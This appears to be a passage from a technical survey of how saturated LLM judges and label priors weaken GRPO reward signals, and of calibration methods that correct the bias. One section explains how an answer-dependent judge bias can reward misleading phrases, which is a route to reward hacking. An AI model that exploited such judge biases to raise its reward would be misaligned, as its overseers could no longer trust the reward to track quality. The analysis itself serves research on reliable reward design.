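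The division cannot revive a dead group. If at least one hard verdict differs, the group receives a substantial update. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, give the total size of the advantages for 0/1 rewards, ignoring their signs, as

Σ|A_i| = 2G√(q(1−q))

where G is the number of answers in the group and q is the share that received a 1. Without the division, the total would be 2Gq(1−q). With seven Yes verdicts and one No, GRPO's total is 66% of what an even split would give, and the undivided total is 44%. A different measure makes the division look stronger still. The sum of the squared advantages is G for every group that isn't dead, however lopsided, as long as ε is negligible.

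Only some current algorithms divide by the group's standard deviation. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) presents ten methods in a common notation, and six of them divide by it, including the widely used variants DAPO and GSPO. Dr. GRPO and the version of GRPO used to train DeepSeek-V3.2 do not.

### Where the restoration breaks down

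The constant ε limits how small a spread the division can rescue. He and colleagues state the sum of squared advantages with ε included. Writing s for the standard deviation of the rewards,

ΣA_i² = G·s² / (s + ε)²

The identity follows from squaring the advantage formula and summing over the group, because the squared differences from the mean sum to G·s². He et al. conclude that the group's contribution to the gradient vanishes as s goes to zero. The sum of squared advantages stays close to G until s approaches the size of ε. With ε = 0.0001 and the spread of 0.0022 from the example, it is still 91% of G. It falls to a quarter of G when s equals ε, which for these four answers happens at b ≈ 9.1, where a middling answer has p ≈ 0.9999. With ε = 0.000001, b would have to reach about 13.7 for the sum to fall that far.

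He and colleagues count a group as collapsed when s is below 0.000001. This threshold suits 0/1 rewards, where the spread is either zero or large. With soft scores and ε = 0.0001, it would miss some groups that contribute almost nothing. For example, a spread of 0.00001 is ten times the threshold but leaves less than 1% of the usual sum.

Rounding can create exact ties much earlier. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in model training, has no values between 0.9961 and 1. It rounds the four probabilities at b = 6 to 0.992, 0.996, 1 and 1, so the two best answers tie. At b = 8 all four round to 1 and the group gives no training signal. An equally strong prior toward No doesn't cause these ties, because bfloat16 stores small numbers to within half a percent of their value. Storing the log-odds, or 1−p, would avoid the problem. Rounding to two decimals causes ties whether the judge prefers Yes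 or No. At b = 6 the scores become 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.00, and GRPO gives the last three answers the same advantage of 0.58.

The training signal can also be lost when the judge runs behind a service that returns only the most probable tokens. Under a strong Yes prior, "No" may be missing from the list. If the program treats the missing probability as zero, p is exactly 1. If it substitutes a fixed low value for log P(No), the log-odds vary only through log P(Yes), which barely changes, so the log-odds reward no longer protects against b. When "No" is listed for some answers but not others, the substitution can also create a gap in reward between answers whose true log-odds are nearly equal.

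Adding the judge's score to a larger reward causes a different problem, because GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the total, which the larger reward largely determines. Suppose a program awards 1 for a correct final answer, and the judge's probability is added to that. In the example, let the answers with e = −1 and e = 1 be correct and the other two wrong. The judge should separate the two correct answers. Their GRPO advantages differ by 0.87 at b = 0 but by only 0.012 at b = 6. At b = 6 the total has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so dividing by it does not restore the differences between the judge's scores, whose own standard deviation is 0.0022.

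Han and colleagues prove a lemma about the limiting case, a judge whose score is constant. In TraceLift, half the reward is whether the second model solved the problem. The other half is a quality score multiplied by the uplift, which is how much the reasoning raised that model's success rate. Let s_i be the success rate with reasoning i, and s_0 the rate with none. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning the same score c, the expected reward is

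0.5(1 + c)·s_i − 0.5c·s_0

The last term is the same for the whole group and the factor in front of s_i is positive, so the reward ranks the answers by success rate alone, and the judge has no effect on the ranking. The lemma describes fairly well a run by Han and colleagues, who used a prompted Qwen model as the judge and found that 573 of 600 logged scores were exactly 1.0. That judge wrote its scores as text, so the run isn't evidence about token probabilities, but the lemma holds however the scores are read from the judge.

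The result also holds for judges that are nearly constant, as long as success rates differ within the group. If every piece of reasoning produces the same success and the same positive uplift, those parts of the reward cancel and only the judge's scores differ. With seven scores of 1.0 and one of 0.9, GRPO gives the reasoning scored 0.9 an advantage of −2.65. A judge that is almost always saturated can therefore have no effect on the advantages in most groups but fully determine them in a few.

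### Without the division

Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the rewards' standard deviation, the probability reward at b = 6 produces advantages about 78 times smaller than at b = 0. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) analyses this undivided form under the name GRPO. It shows that the gradient scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, and it bounds how many answers can have an advantage above a chosen size. For rewards with a standard deviation of 0.0022 and groups of eight, at most about 4% of answers can have an advantage larger than 0.01. The paper's conclusion that the signal fades as rewards become similar applies to the divided version only once ε or rounding affects the advantages.

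Even under Dr. GRPO, the optimiser can largely undo the shrinkage if the judge has the same strong prior on every prompt and so shrinks every group's rewards by about the same factor. AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each update by a running estimate of how large recent gradients have been. Fontana and colleagues prove that multiplying all the rewards by one factor then leaves the updates unchanged, provided that there is no KL penalty and that AdamW's stability constant is negligible. They note that this constant is usually 10⁻⁸ but that some reinforcement learning code sets it to 10⁻⁵, which may be too large to ignore when gradients are small.

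Label priors are unlikely to be so uniform, because they shift with the subject and wording of the text. If b is near 0 on half the prompts and near 6 on the other half, AdamW scales the whole batch together, so the second half still contributes almost nothing to the update. If training includes a KL penalty, rewards 78 times smaller also make the penalty 78 times stronger by comparison, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

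### Noise at full strength

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences, including random ones. Suppose four answers are equally good, and slight variations in wording move the judge's log-odds by −0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02. The GRPO advantages are −1.71, 0.69, 0.34 and 0.69. Their squares sum to 4, the same total as for the group in which e ran from −1 to 1, so the training signal from noise is as large as it was from real differences. Under Dr. GRPO, no advantage in this group would exceed 0.05 in magnitude.

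A label prior makes this worse only for some kinds of noise. The logistic function shrinks e_i and any noise in the log-odds by about the same factor, and the division enlarges both again, so their ratio barely changes. Noise that enters later, for example through rounding or another small reward term, does not shrink with e_i. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.002, added to the probabilities in the example, make up about 0.01% of the reward variance at b = 0 and about 45% at b = 6.

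Such errors can also reverse the order of two answers. Han and colleagues show that the chance of a reversal is at most the sum of the two scores' noise variances divided by the square of the true gap. This bound holds for any distribution of independent errors, but it is loose. At b = 6, the gap between the two best answers is 0.0009 and the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information about the chance of a reversal. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the second-best answer has a 37% chance of scoring higher than the best. At b = 0, the gap is 0.157 and a reversal practically never happens.

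### How often hard verdicts all agree

For hard verdicts, the question is how often a whole group agrees. Let q be the probability that the judge says Yes to an answer the policy writes for this prompt. If the verdicts are independent, all G are Yes with probability q^G and all are No with probability (1−q)^G. A group cannot be both, so

P(dead group) = q^G + (1−q)^G

| Yes-rate q | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
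|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, derive the same formula for programs that test code, where q is the policy's success rate. They also calculate that most groups of eight are dead when q is below 0.083 or, by symmetry, above 0.917. For groups of 32, the limits are 0.021 and 0.979.

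A modest label prior is enough to produce these rates. If e_i is normally distributed with the example's spread of 0.74, then b ≈ 1.5 gives a Yes-rate of 98%. A middling answer then has p ≈ 0.82, which hardly looks saturated, yet the hard verdict removes the training signal from 85% of groups of eight. With the same judge, the probability reward would keep roughly two-thirds of its spread.

Larger groups lose the training signal less often, but they also give more weight to a single verdict that differs from the rest, even if it is a mistake. If one of G verdicts is No and the others are Yes, GRPO gives the answer judged No an advantage of −√(G−1), which is −2.65 for eight answers and −7.94 for 64.

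In a rubric, the formula applies to each criterion separately. If eight criteria each have a Yes-rate of 98% and their verdicts are independent, all eight answers receive the same total reward in only about 27% of groups. A training log would therefore record about 27% of groups as dead, although an average of about 85% of the criteria in each group contribute nothing to the comparison.

The independence assumption is reasonable for a single prompt, because answers that the policy samples separately are independent draws even if they turn out alike. Aphale and Liu's concern that such answers often begin with the same words therefore doesn't undermine it. The assumption can fail when a judge reads all the answers in one context, because one verdict can then influence the next.

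A bigger source of error is using an average Yes-rate for many prompts. Because the formula curves upwards, applying it to the average rate can underestimate the share of dead groups but never overestimate it. Suppose the judge says Yes to 95% of answers on half the prompts and to 5% on the other half. Its overall Yes-rate is 50%, for which the formula predicts under 1% dead groups of eight, but the true figure is 66%. Aphale and Liu's example has this limitation. They report that 85% of one model's groups carried no gradient when its success rate fell to 2% during training, but they calculated this from the average success rate on 40 evaluation problems and did not count dead groups in the training data.

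### Reward spread and the speed of learning

Two papers led by Noam Razin connect the spread of rewards to the speed of learning in general, without reference to judges or labels. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for a single prompt

size of expected gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output, γ measures how strongly the model's parameters can move its token scores, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over everything the policy might write. The mean reward does not appear, so the gradient vanishes for a prompt with uniformly poor answers just as it does for one with uniformly good answers.

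The effect comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so raising the probability of one output lowers that of others. If all the probable outputs earn nearly the same reward, moving probability among them hardly changes the average reward, and an output with a much better reward is too improbable to affect it much.

In the worked example, a 78-fold drop in s lowers this upper bound about 18-fold. The expected gradient can fall by more than that. For example, it would fall 78-fold if every reward shrank by exactly that factor.

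Poor exploration could also explain slow learning, because a policy that never samples a good answer can't learn from it. Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that a small gradient was enough to stall learning even without this problem. They trained small networks on classification tasks with few possible outputs, where they could compute the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. For some inputs, they first trained the network to favour several wrong labels that all had the same reward. Reinforcement learning then failed to reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct labels did so quickly.

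A higher learning rate does not solve the problem, because it multiplies every prompt's contribution by the same factor. On a question-answering dataset with many low-spread prompts, the average training reward was 0.10 at the default rate and between 0.01 and 0.05 at rates ten to a thousand times higher.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The 78-fold drop in spread reduces V about 6,100-fold and raises the minimum time by the same factor of 18.

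The paper's second theorem concerns accuracy, defined as the share of answer pairs that the reward ranks correctly. Training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate reward can raise the true reward quickly if it gives a much higher score to one good output. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every possible output. The first case fits the judge in the example, which ranks the four answers in the same order at b = 6 as at b = 0 because the logistic function preserves order. A test of ranking accuracy would therefore detect no difference. In the paper's training runs, a perfectly accurate reward with low variance improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did, which supports the theorem's prediction.

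Reward variance depends on both the judge and the policy. The third theorem shows that one reward can be more effective than another for training some initial policies and less effective for others. A judge with the same label prior may separate a weak policy's answers well but score all of a stronger policy's answers near 1.

Both papers analyse rewards without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so their theorems describe Dr. GRPO more directly than standard GRPO. Razin, Wang and colleagues put different reward models on a common scale before comparing them, but they use one scale per model, not one per group. Dividing within each group would enlarge the tiny, correctly ordered differences that make training with their accurate reward slow. The theorems are therefore a good guide to a saturated judge when the division is omitted or a larger reward is mixed in. For standard GRPO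 with exact soft scores, the theorems imply a worse problem than the calculation above does.

### When the bias varies with the answer

So far, b has been the same for every answer in a group. It can differ between prompts without harming the log-odds reward, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. If medical vocabulary pushes a judge towards "Yes" and legal vocabulary pushes it towards "No", each push cancels within a group as long as all the answers in that group use the vocabulary to the same extent.

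They often won't. One answer may use more clinical terms than another, or repeat more of the question's wording. The bias then has a part that changes with the answer, and the log-odds become

Δ_i = b + k·x_i + v_i

where x_i is the quality of the answer, k is how strongly the judge responds to quality, and v_i is the extra bias. The earlier e_i is the sum of the last two terms. Subtracting the group mean removes b but leaves the differences in v_i, and the division preserves their size relative to the differences in quality.

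Suppose k = 1 and the worst of the four answers contains phrases that add 2 to its log-odds. Relative to b, the log-odds are now 1, −0.3, 0.3 and 1. With log-odds as the reward, the GRPO advantages are 0.92, −1.47, −0.37 and 0.92, so the worst answer is reinforced as much as the best. The group still has a normal-looking spread of rewards, but the policy learns to write the phrases, which is more harmful than training with a judge that outputs Yes for every answer.

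The program can introduce such a bias itself if it draws new solved examples for the judge's prompt each time it scores an answer. The labels of those examples can shift the judge's verdicts, so each answer would get a different prior. Using the same examples for the whole group keeps that shift in b, where it cancels.

The training signal also depends on k. If k is small but not zero, the judge responds weakly to quality, and the division can enlarge that response, along with any noise and any v_i. If k is zero, the judge doesn't respond to quality at all, so removing b leaves only v_i and noise, and none of the four rewards can recover the quality differences.

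## Tests of calibration methods on fixed data

If a label prior pushes every verdict the same way, a natural remedy is to estimate the prior and subtract it. This is one meaning of calibration. The other is making stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 really do satisfy the criterion. For a judge with two labels, most methods of both kinds apply the same formula to the log-odds Δ:

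Δ′ = a·Δ − c

The constant c moves the threshold between Yes and No, and the factor a stretches or compresses the scale. Methods for removing a label prior set a to 1 and differ mainly in how they estimate c.

Researchers have tested these methods on fixed collections of texts, without training a policy on the corrected scores. Most of the texts are unrelated to one another, so a gain in accuracy may come only from a better threshold. It doesn't show that the judge is better at telling apart several answers to one prompt.

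### Content-free inputs

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, estimates the prior by having the model classify a text with nothing in it. The program keeps the prompt and its solved examples, puts "N/A" where the text would go, and records the probability of each label. It then divides the label probabilities of every real text by these recorded values and picks the label with the largest quotient. With two labels, this amounts to subtracting

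c = log P(Yes | "N/A") − log P(No | "N/A")

GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive, which made the log-odds c 0.48, so a review needed a probability above 0.618 to count as positive. The method needs no labelled data and only one extra run of the model per content-free text, because the result applies to every input with the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string.

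The gains on GPT-3 were large where the uncorrected model did badly. On news topics with four solved examples, the largest model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. On a 14-topic dataset without examples, it rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. On RTE, where the model decides whether one passage implies another, accuracy stayed at 57.8% without examples and fell from 66.2% to 65.5% with eight.

The choice of content-free text also affected accuracy, and the best choice cannot be predicted from the text itself. In one film-review test, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free text, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters.

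Contextual calibration can reduce accuracy on tasks with two texts. When a question and its candidate answer are both "N/A", PaLM 2 treats them as a match, so the method corrects for a preference that the model doesn't show on real pairs. In tests by Zhou, Wan and colleagues, this cut the small PaLM 2's accuracy on question–sentence pairs from 81.2% to 56.9%. Over 13 tasks, contextual calibration lowered that model's average from 66.2% to 62.4% but raised the large model's from 75.2% to 77.8%.

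Fei and colleagues designed domain-context calibration to measure the effect of a task's vocabulary, which "N/A" does not measure. The program collects the words of the unlabelled texts and randomly draws enough of them to make a text of average length. It repeats this 20 times, averages the label probabilities for the 20 jumbled texts, and divides each real text's label probabilities by that average, as before. The method requires 20 extra runs per prompt and unlabelled texts from the task.

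Fei and colleagues tested the method on 24 datasets with GPT-J and on some of them with GPT-3. Macro-F1 rose by an average of 20% with GPT-J and 18% with GPT-3. The gains were largest on tasks whose vocabulary biased the model most, as the results for three tweet datasets show.

| Model and examples | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
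| GPT-J, eight | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, eight | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Jumbled words can also distort the calibration. On the question–sentence pairs, domain-context calibration lowered the small PaLM 2's accuracy from 81.2% to 65.6%, perhaps because the model found accidental connections between the random words and the solved examples.

Reif and Schwartz independently tested both methods on their 279 tasks. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made the label bias of instruction-tuned models substantially worse. Domain-context calibration helped most when the prompt had few or no examples, but it mostly failed on instruction-tuned models given eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suspect that placeholders and random words look unlike anything in the curated data used for instruction tuning. These failures matter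 for LLM judges, which are nearly always instruction-tuned models.

### Real inputs

Batch calibration uses real, unlabelled inputs instead of artificial texts. It averages each label's log-probability over a batch of these inputs and subtracts that average from the label's score on each input. With two labels, c is the mean log-odds of the batch. The method needs no extra runs of the model, and Zhou, Wan and colleagues found that about ten inputs were enough.

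They describe dividing by the average probability as equivalent, but the two methods differ slightly because the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms. For four answers with log-odds of 2.0, 2.7, 3.3 and 4.0, averaging the log-odds means subtracting 3.0, while averaging the probabilities means subtracting 2.77.

With one solved example per class, batch calibration raised the 13-task average from 66.2% to 74.4% for the small PaLM 2 and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the large one. The large model's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 87.9% on the question–sentence pairs, but fell by about three points on two tasks about whether sentences mean the same thing.

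The method can also introduce errors if Yes is the correct answer for most inputs in a batch. Their mean log-odds will then be high even for a judge with no label prior, and subtracting the mean will turn some correct Yes verdicts into No. A variant multiplies c by a strength chosen to maximise accuracy on labelled data. It raised the small model's average from 74.3% to 75.3% but lowered accuracy on some tasks. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) applied batch calibration to models that generate text by repeatedly filling in masked positions, but as a way to find where the bias lies rather than as a fix to deploy.

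Reif and Schwartz use the solved examples in the prompt instead. Their leave-one-out calibration removes one example, has the model classify it using the others, and repeats this for each example. Averaging the resulting probabilities within each label and then across labels keeps an unbalanced set of examples from distorting the bias estimate. With 8 or 16 examples, this method did much better than contextual and domain-context calibration on both accuracy and label bias, but accuracy still differed considerably between classes.

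### Swapping the options

When a judge chooses between lettered options, swapping the options can separate its preference for a letter from its preference for an answer. Suppose the log-odds of A over B are 1.5 when A means "satisfied" and 0.9 when A means "not satisfied". The average, 1.2, is the preference for A, and half the difference, 0.3, is the preference for "satisfied". The judge chose A both times, but subtracting the preference for A makes the verdict "satisfied" both times.

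Zheng and colleagues compare two ways of using this idea with four or five options. One, order averaging, runs the model once for each rotation of the options, so that every option appears once under every letter, and then averages each option's probabilities. With four options, this takes four runs instead of one.

Their own method, PriDe, assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for the letter times a belief about the option printed beside it:

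P(letter i) ∝ prior(i) × belief(option beside i)

Each letter is paired with each option once across the rotations, so averaging the log probabilities over all rotations makes the beliefs contribute equally to every letter. The remaining differences between letters come from the prior. PriDe estimates the prior this way on about 5% of the questions, then divides the letter probabilities by it on the rest. It needs no labeled data and takes 1.15 times the compute of running each question once.

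On the science questions of the ARC benchmark, order averaging raised the accuracy of 20 models by 5.7 points on average and cut the spread of recall across letters by 8.6 points. PriDe raised accuracy by 1.3 points and cut the spread by 5.6. PriDe could also add bias to a model that had little, as with the largest Llama 2 base model, whose spread rose from 2.3 to 5.2 points. A prior estimated on one subject usually worked on others, but accuracy fell slightly when the subjects differed greatly, so Zheng and colleagues advise estimating it again when the questions change.

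Order averaging flattens the probabilities, which is a drawback for soft rewards. On a general knowledge test, it lowered Llama-30B's average probability for its top choice from 0.50 to 0.31, while PriDe left it at 0.49. In a saturated judge, averaging probabilities corrects the verdict but leaves the scores close together. For example, if the preference for label A is 6 in log-odds and two answers have content preferences of −1 and 1, their averaged scores are 0.497 and 0.503. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.27 and 0.73.

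Swapping letters also does not remove any preference for the affirmative verdict, because that preference follows the content. Huang found such a preference in GPT-5.6-Luna. PriDe would count it as part of the model's belief about the answer.

### Labels of several tokens

Normalised contextual calibration is meant for labels of unequal length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities, then divide it by the label's baseline probability on content-free inputs:

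score(y) = (P(t₁) × … × P(tₙ))^(1/n) / baseline(y)

The division corrects the inflated averages of labels whose later tokens are easy to predict. The method needs no labelled data beyond any solved examples in the prompt, but it needs the probability of every token in every label, which many commercial services don't provide.

The tests used eight datasets, five models and five solved examples. The method's average macro-F1 was 6.9 to 8.8 points above that of the next best method. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the score on a dataset of 77 banking requests rose from 37.8 to 59.5. Contextual calibration without the length correction scored 0.1 there. Short labels have a much higher probability than long ones when the input is "N/A", so dividing by that probability lowers their scores so much that the method picks the longest labels almost regardless of the text.

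On the two datasets with only four or five labels, the full method did worse than uncorrected probabilities in almost every case. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 83.8 to 78.0 on news topics and from 42.3 to 38.2 on five-step sentiment ratings. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think the correction was unnecessary because the solved examples already showed the model every label. A judge that chooses among "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" is more like these cases than like one with 77 labels.

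### Labelled examples

Platt scaling is logistic regression with the judge's log-odds, Δ, as its only input. The corrected probability is σ(aΔ − c), where a and c are chosen to make the correct labels in a labeled sample most probable. This doesn't require guessing what a neutral text looks like, but c also depends on the share of positive labels in the sample. A correction fitted where 90% of the answers deserve a Yes will overestimate the probability of Yes where only half do.

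With labelled data, moving the threshold alone can be enough, as it was for GPT-3 on film reviews. On news topics, Zhao and colleagues found that contextual calibration had similar accuracy to the best rescaling they could find using labelled data. The labels therefore added little on this task, where "N/A" happened to give a good estimate of the bias.

In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) corrects continuous judge scores using a modest set of answers that have both a judge score and a trusted score. A linear fit can correct a judge that is uniformly lenient or strict. However many labelled answers are available, it cannot fully correct a judge that compresses part of its range, because that distortion is not linear.

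### Safety classifiers

The large test most similar to rubric grading was of guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets and computed scores from the label tokens.

They measured calibration in the second sense, using expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sorted verdicts into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by bin size. If every verdict had 95% confidence and 75% were correct, the ECE would be 20%. Besides contextual and batch calibration, they tested temperature scaling, which sets c to 0 and fits only a. This changes the model's confidence but not its verdicts.

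| Guard model and task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard2, prompts | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-D, responses | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| HarmBench-Mistral, responses | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

The figures are average ECE in percent. Contextual calibration lowered average ECE for five of the six models that classified prompts but raised it for seven of the nine that classified responses. Liu, Huang and colleagues suggest that the prior is harder to estimate when the input contains both a user's message and a response.

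Their results also fit a simpler explanation. The content-free text was a single space, and a blank response is safe, so a model that calls it safe is correct. Contextual calibration treats that correct verdict as a label prior. Five models gave a blank exchange at least an 89% probability of being safe, and contextual calibration raised the ECE of all five on responses by more than six points. For the other four, the change ranged from −7.1 to +2.0 points.

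WildGuard rated a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction pushed every prompt strongly towards "unsafe". Its ECE fell almost to zero on two datasets that contain only unsafe prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where about two thirds of the prompts are safe.

The same problem affects rubric judges. If the criterion is "warns that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy" and the answer is "N/A", the correct verdict is No. A program that treats this No as a label prior will push verdicts on real answers towards Yes, which makes a lenient judge even more lenient.

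Batch calibration raised the average ECE on prompts for all six models. The increase was especially large on the two datasets with only unsafe prompts, where WildGuard's ECE rose from 4.4% to 25.2% and from 6.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting the batch average shifted the predictions for some of these unsafe prompts towards "safe".

Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, even though the temperature came from a different dataset of 450 prompts. Using a hundred labelled examples from the target dataset worked better. For Llama-Guard on prompts, this reduced the ECE from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the temperature from the other dataset reduced it to 26.0%.

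### One group before and after correction

This example uses the same four answers as the earlier tables, with answer-dependent log-odds of −1, −0.3, 0.3 and 1. The judge has a label prior of 3, which a calibration method estimates as 3.2. The advantages below are for GRPO with ε omitted.

| | Worst | Second worst | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before correction** | | | | |
| Log-odds | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
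| Probability p | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Hard verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage from verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage from p | −1.57 | −0.11 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| **After subtracting 3.2** | | | | |
| Log-odds | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability p | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Hard verdict | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage from verdict | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage from p | −1.32 | −0.46 | 0.40 | 1.37 |

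For hard verdicts, the correction restores the reward signal in a group whose verdicts were all the same, but only if the estimate of the prior is accurate enough. An estimate between 2 and 4 separates at least one answer from the rest, whereas an estimate of 4.5 would turn four Yes verdicts into four No verdicts. The permitted error depends on how far apart the answers' scores are, not on the size of the prior, so the estimate must become more precise as a policy's answers become more alike.

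The correction increases the spread of soft scores from 0.038 to 0.170. This matters most under Dr. GRPO, because standard GRPO already rescales the differences, so there the correction mainly evens out the spacing between scores. When the reward is log-odds, the prior already cancels and the correction changes nothing.

The correction keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot fix a pair that the judge ranked wrongly. Platt scaling has the same limit as long as a is positive. Temperature scaling does even less for hard verdicts. Dividing the log-odds by 3 leaves all four answers above the threshold and raises the spread of p only to 0.048.

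The way corrected probabilities are normalised can spoil a soft reward. Zhao and colleagues write their correction as a softmax applied to the divided probabilities, and Reif and Schwartz use the same form. It picks the same label as rescaling the divided probabilities to sum to one, but it gives different scores. In this example, the softmax score could never exceed about 0.74, however much probability the judge gave Yes, so the best answers would still receive similar scores.

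The program must also subtract the prior before it rounds the scores, because no later correction can separate answers whose scores have rounded to the same value. If the service never returned a probability for "No", a correction cannot recover it either.

### Biases that vary with the answer

If the worst answer contains the misleading phrases from the earlier example, which add 2 to its log-odds, every hard verdict is still Yes before the correction. Subtracting 3.2 changes the log-odds to 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, so the worst answer gets a Yes and only the second worst gets a No. GRPO now gives the worst answer an advantage of 0.58. The group provided no training signal before the correction, but training on it now reinforces the misleading phrases.

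A correction can remove such a bias only if it depends on the answer. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes one such method, CaLLM, which looks for patterns in a judge's errors across a representation of the inputs. CaLLM raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average and reduced log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, by about 24%. Both measures can improve when a threshold moves, so they don't show how much better the judge ranked answers to the same prompt. CaLLM can correct only biases that the chosen representation reveals.

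### Centring on the group

If batch calibration used each group's own mean log-odds as c, the verdicts would disagree in every group whose log-odds differ at all, and dead groups would almost disappear.

But some groups should give no reward signal. Suppose four answers all contain the pregnancy warning, and small differences in wording give them log-odds of 2.95, 3.02, 3.01 and 3.02. Their mean is 3.00, so thresholding at the mean gives the first answer a No and the others a Yes. GRPO then gives the first answer an advantage of −1.73 for a difference of less than 0.1 in log-odds. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, no longer prevents this, because the threshold has already turned the difference into a full point of reward. The first answer would still get an advantage of −0.75.

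The guard-model results show this effect in real data. On the datasets with only unsafe prompts, where every prompt deserved the same verdict, subtracting the average made the scores worse. An estimate of c avoids forcing disagreement only if it comes from outside the group, for example from labelled answers to many prompts.

An estimate of c from many prompts can still be wrong for a particular prompt. Liu, Huang and colleagues blanked out the responses and kept the users' prompts. Llama-Guard3 rated the blank responses safe with an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones, so a single value of c can't fit both. We can estimate c separately for each prompt, but if the sample contains only good answers, their quality will look like a label prior.

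### Drift during training

A prior estimated before training can go out of date as the policy changes. If every log-odds value in the worked group later rises by 1.5, subtracting 3.2 leaves 0.3, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.3. All four verdicts are then Yes, and the group again gives no reward signal. The same scores could arise because the policy learned to satisfy the criterion, in which case the verdicts are correct, or because its answers became longer or more clinical in a way the judge favours.

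Guard models provide some evidence that a judge's errors depend on which model wrote the text. When models responded to attempts to bypass their safety training, Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on Llama 2's responses and 49.4% on those from Solar, another open model. These subsets contain only 33 to 69 responses each, so the individual figures are noisy, but every guard model's ECE differed greatly between subsets. A policy may also change enough during training to shift the judge's errors.

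Updating the estimate continuously creates another problem. Zhou, Wan and colleagues give a running version of batch calibration:

new estimate = n/(n+1) × old estimate + 1/(n+1) × latest batch

This is a plain average of all the batches so far. After 99 batches, the next one has a weight of 1%, so the estimate falls further behind a changing policy. Giving recent batches more weight would fix the lag, but the threshold would then rise as the answers improved, and the same answer could get a Yes early in training and a No later.

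Labels for a sample of the current policy's answers can be used to distinguish real improvement from a shift in the prior. If people or a trusted checker agree that nearly all the answers satisfy the criterion, the threshold should not change. If they reject many answers that the judge accepts, the program can refit c.

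## Comparisons of written verdicts, token probabilities and hidden-state probes

Subtracting a label prior does not change how a judge ranks the answers, but using a different readout can, because the score then comes from a different part of the judge's computation. Several studies have compared readouts on fixed sets of answers, and their results depend heavily on how much labelled data each readout uses.

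### Five readouts of one judge

Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5. For answer A, it assigns a probability of 0.1 to 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, as in the earlier rating example. For answer B, it assigns 0.3 to 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.1 to 5. The probabilities favour A, but not every readout gives A a higher reward.

A judge that always writes its most probable token outputs the mode, which is 4 for both answers, so the difference between them disappears. If each rating is instead drawn at random from its distribution, A's rating is higher than B's 45% of the time, equal 42% of the time and lower 13% of the time. The probability-weighted mean is 4.2 for A and 3.8 for B, and a program can compute it from one run of the model.

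Sampling verdicts can also give equally good answers different rewards. If a judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for each of eight equally good answers, about a third of such groups will contain at least one sampled "No". GRPO then gives a large negative advantage to an answer that is as good as the others.

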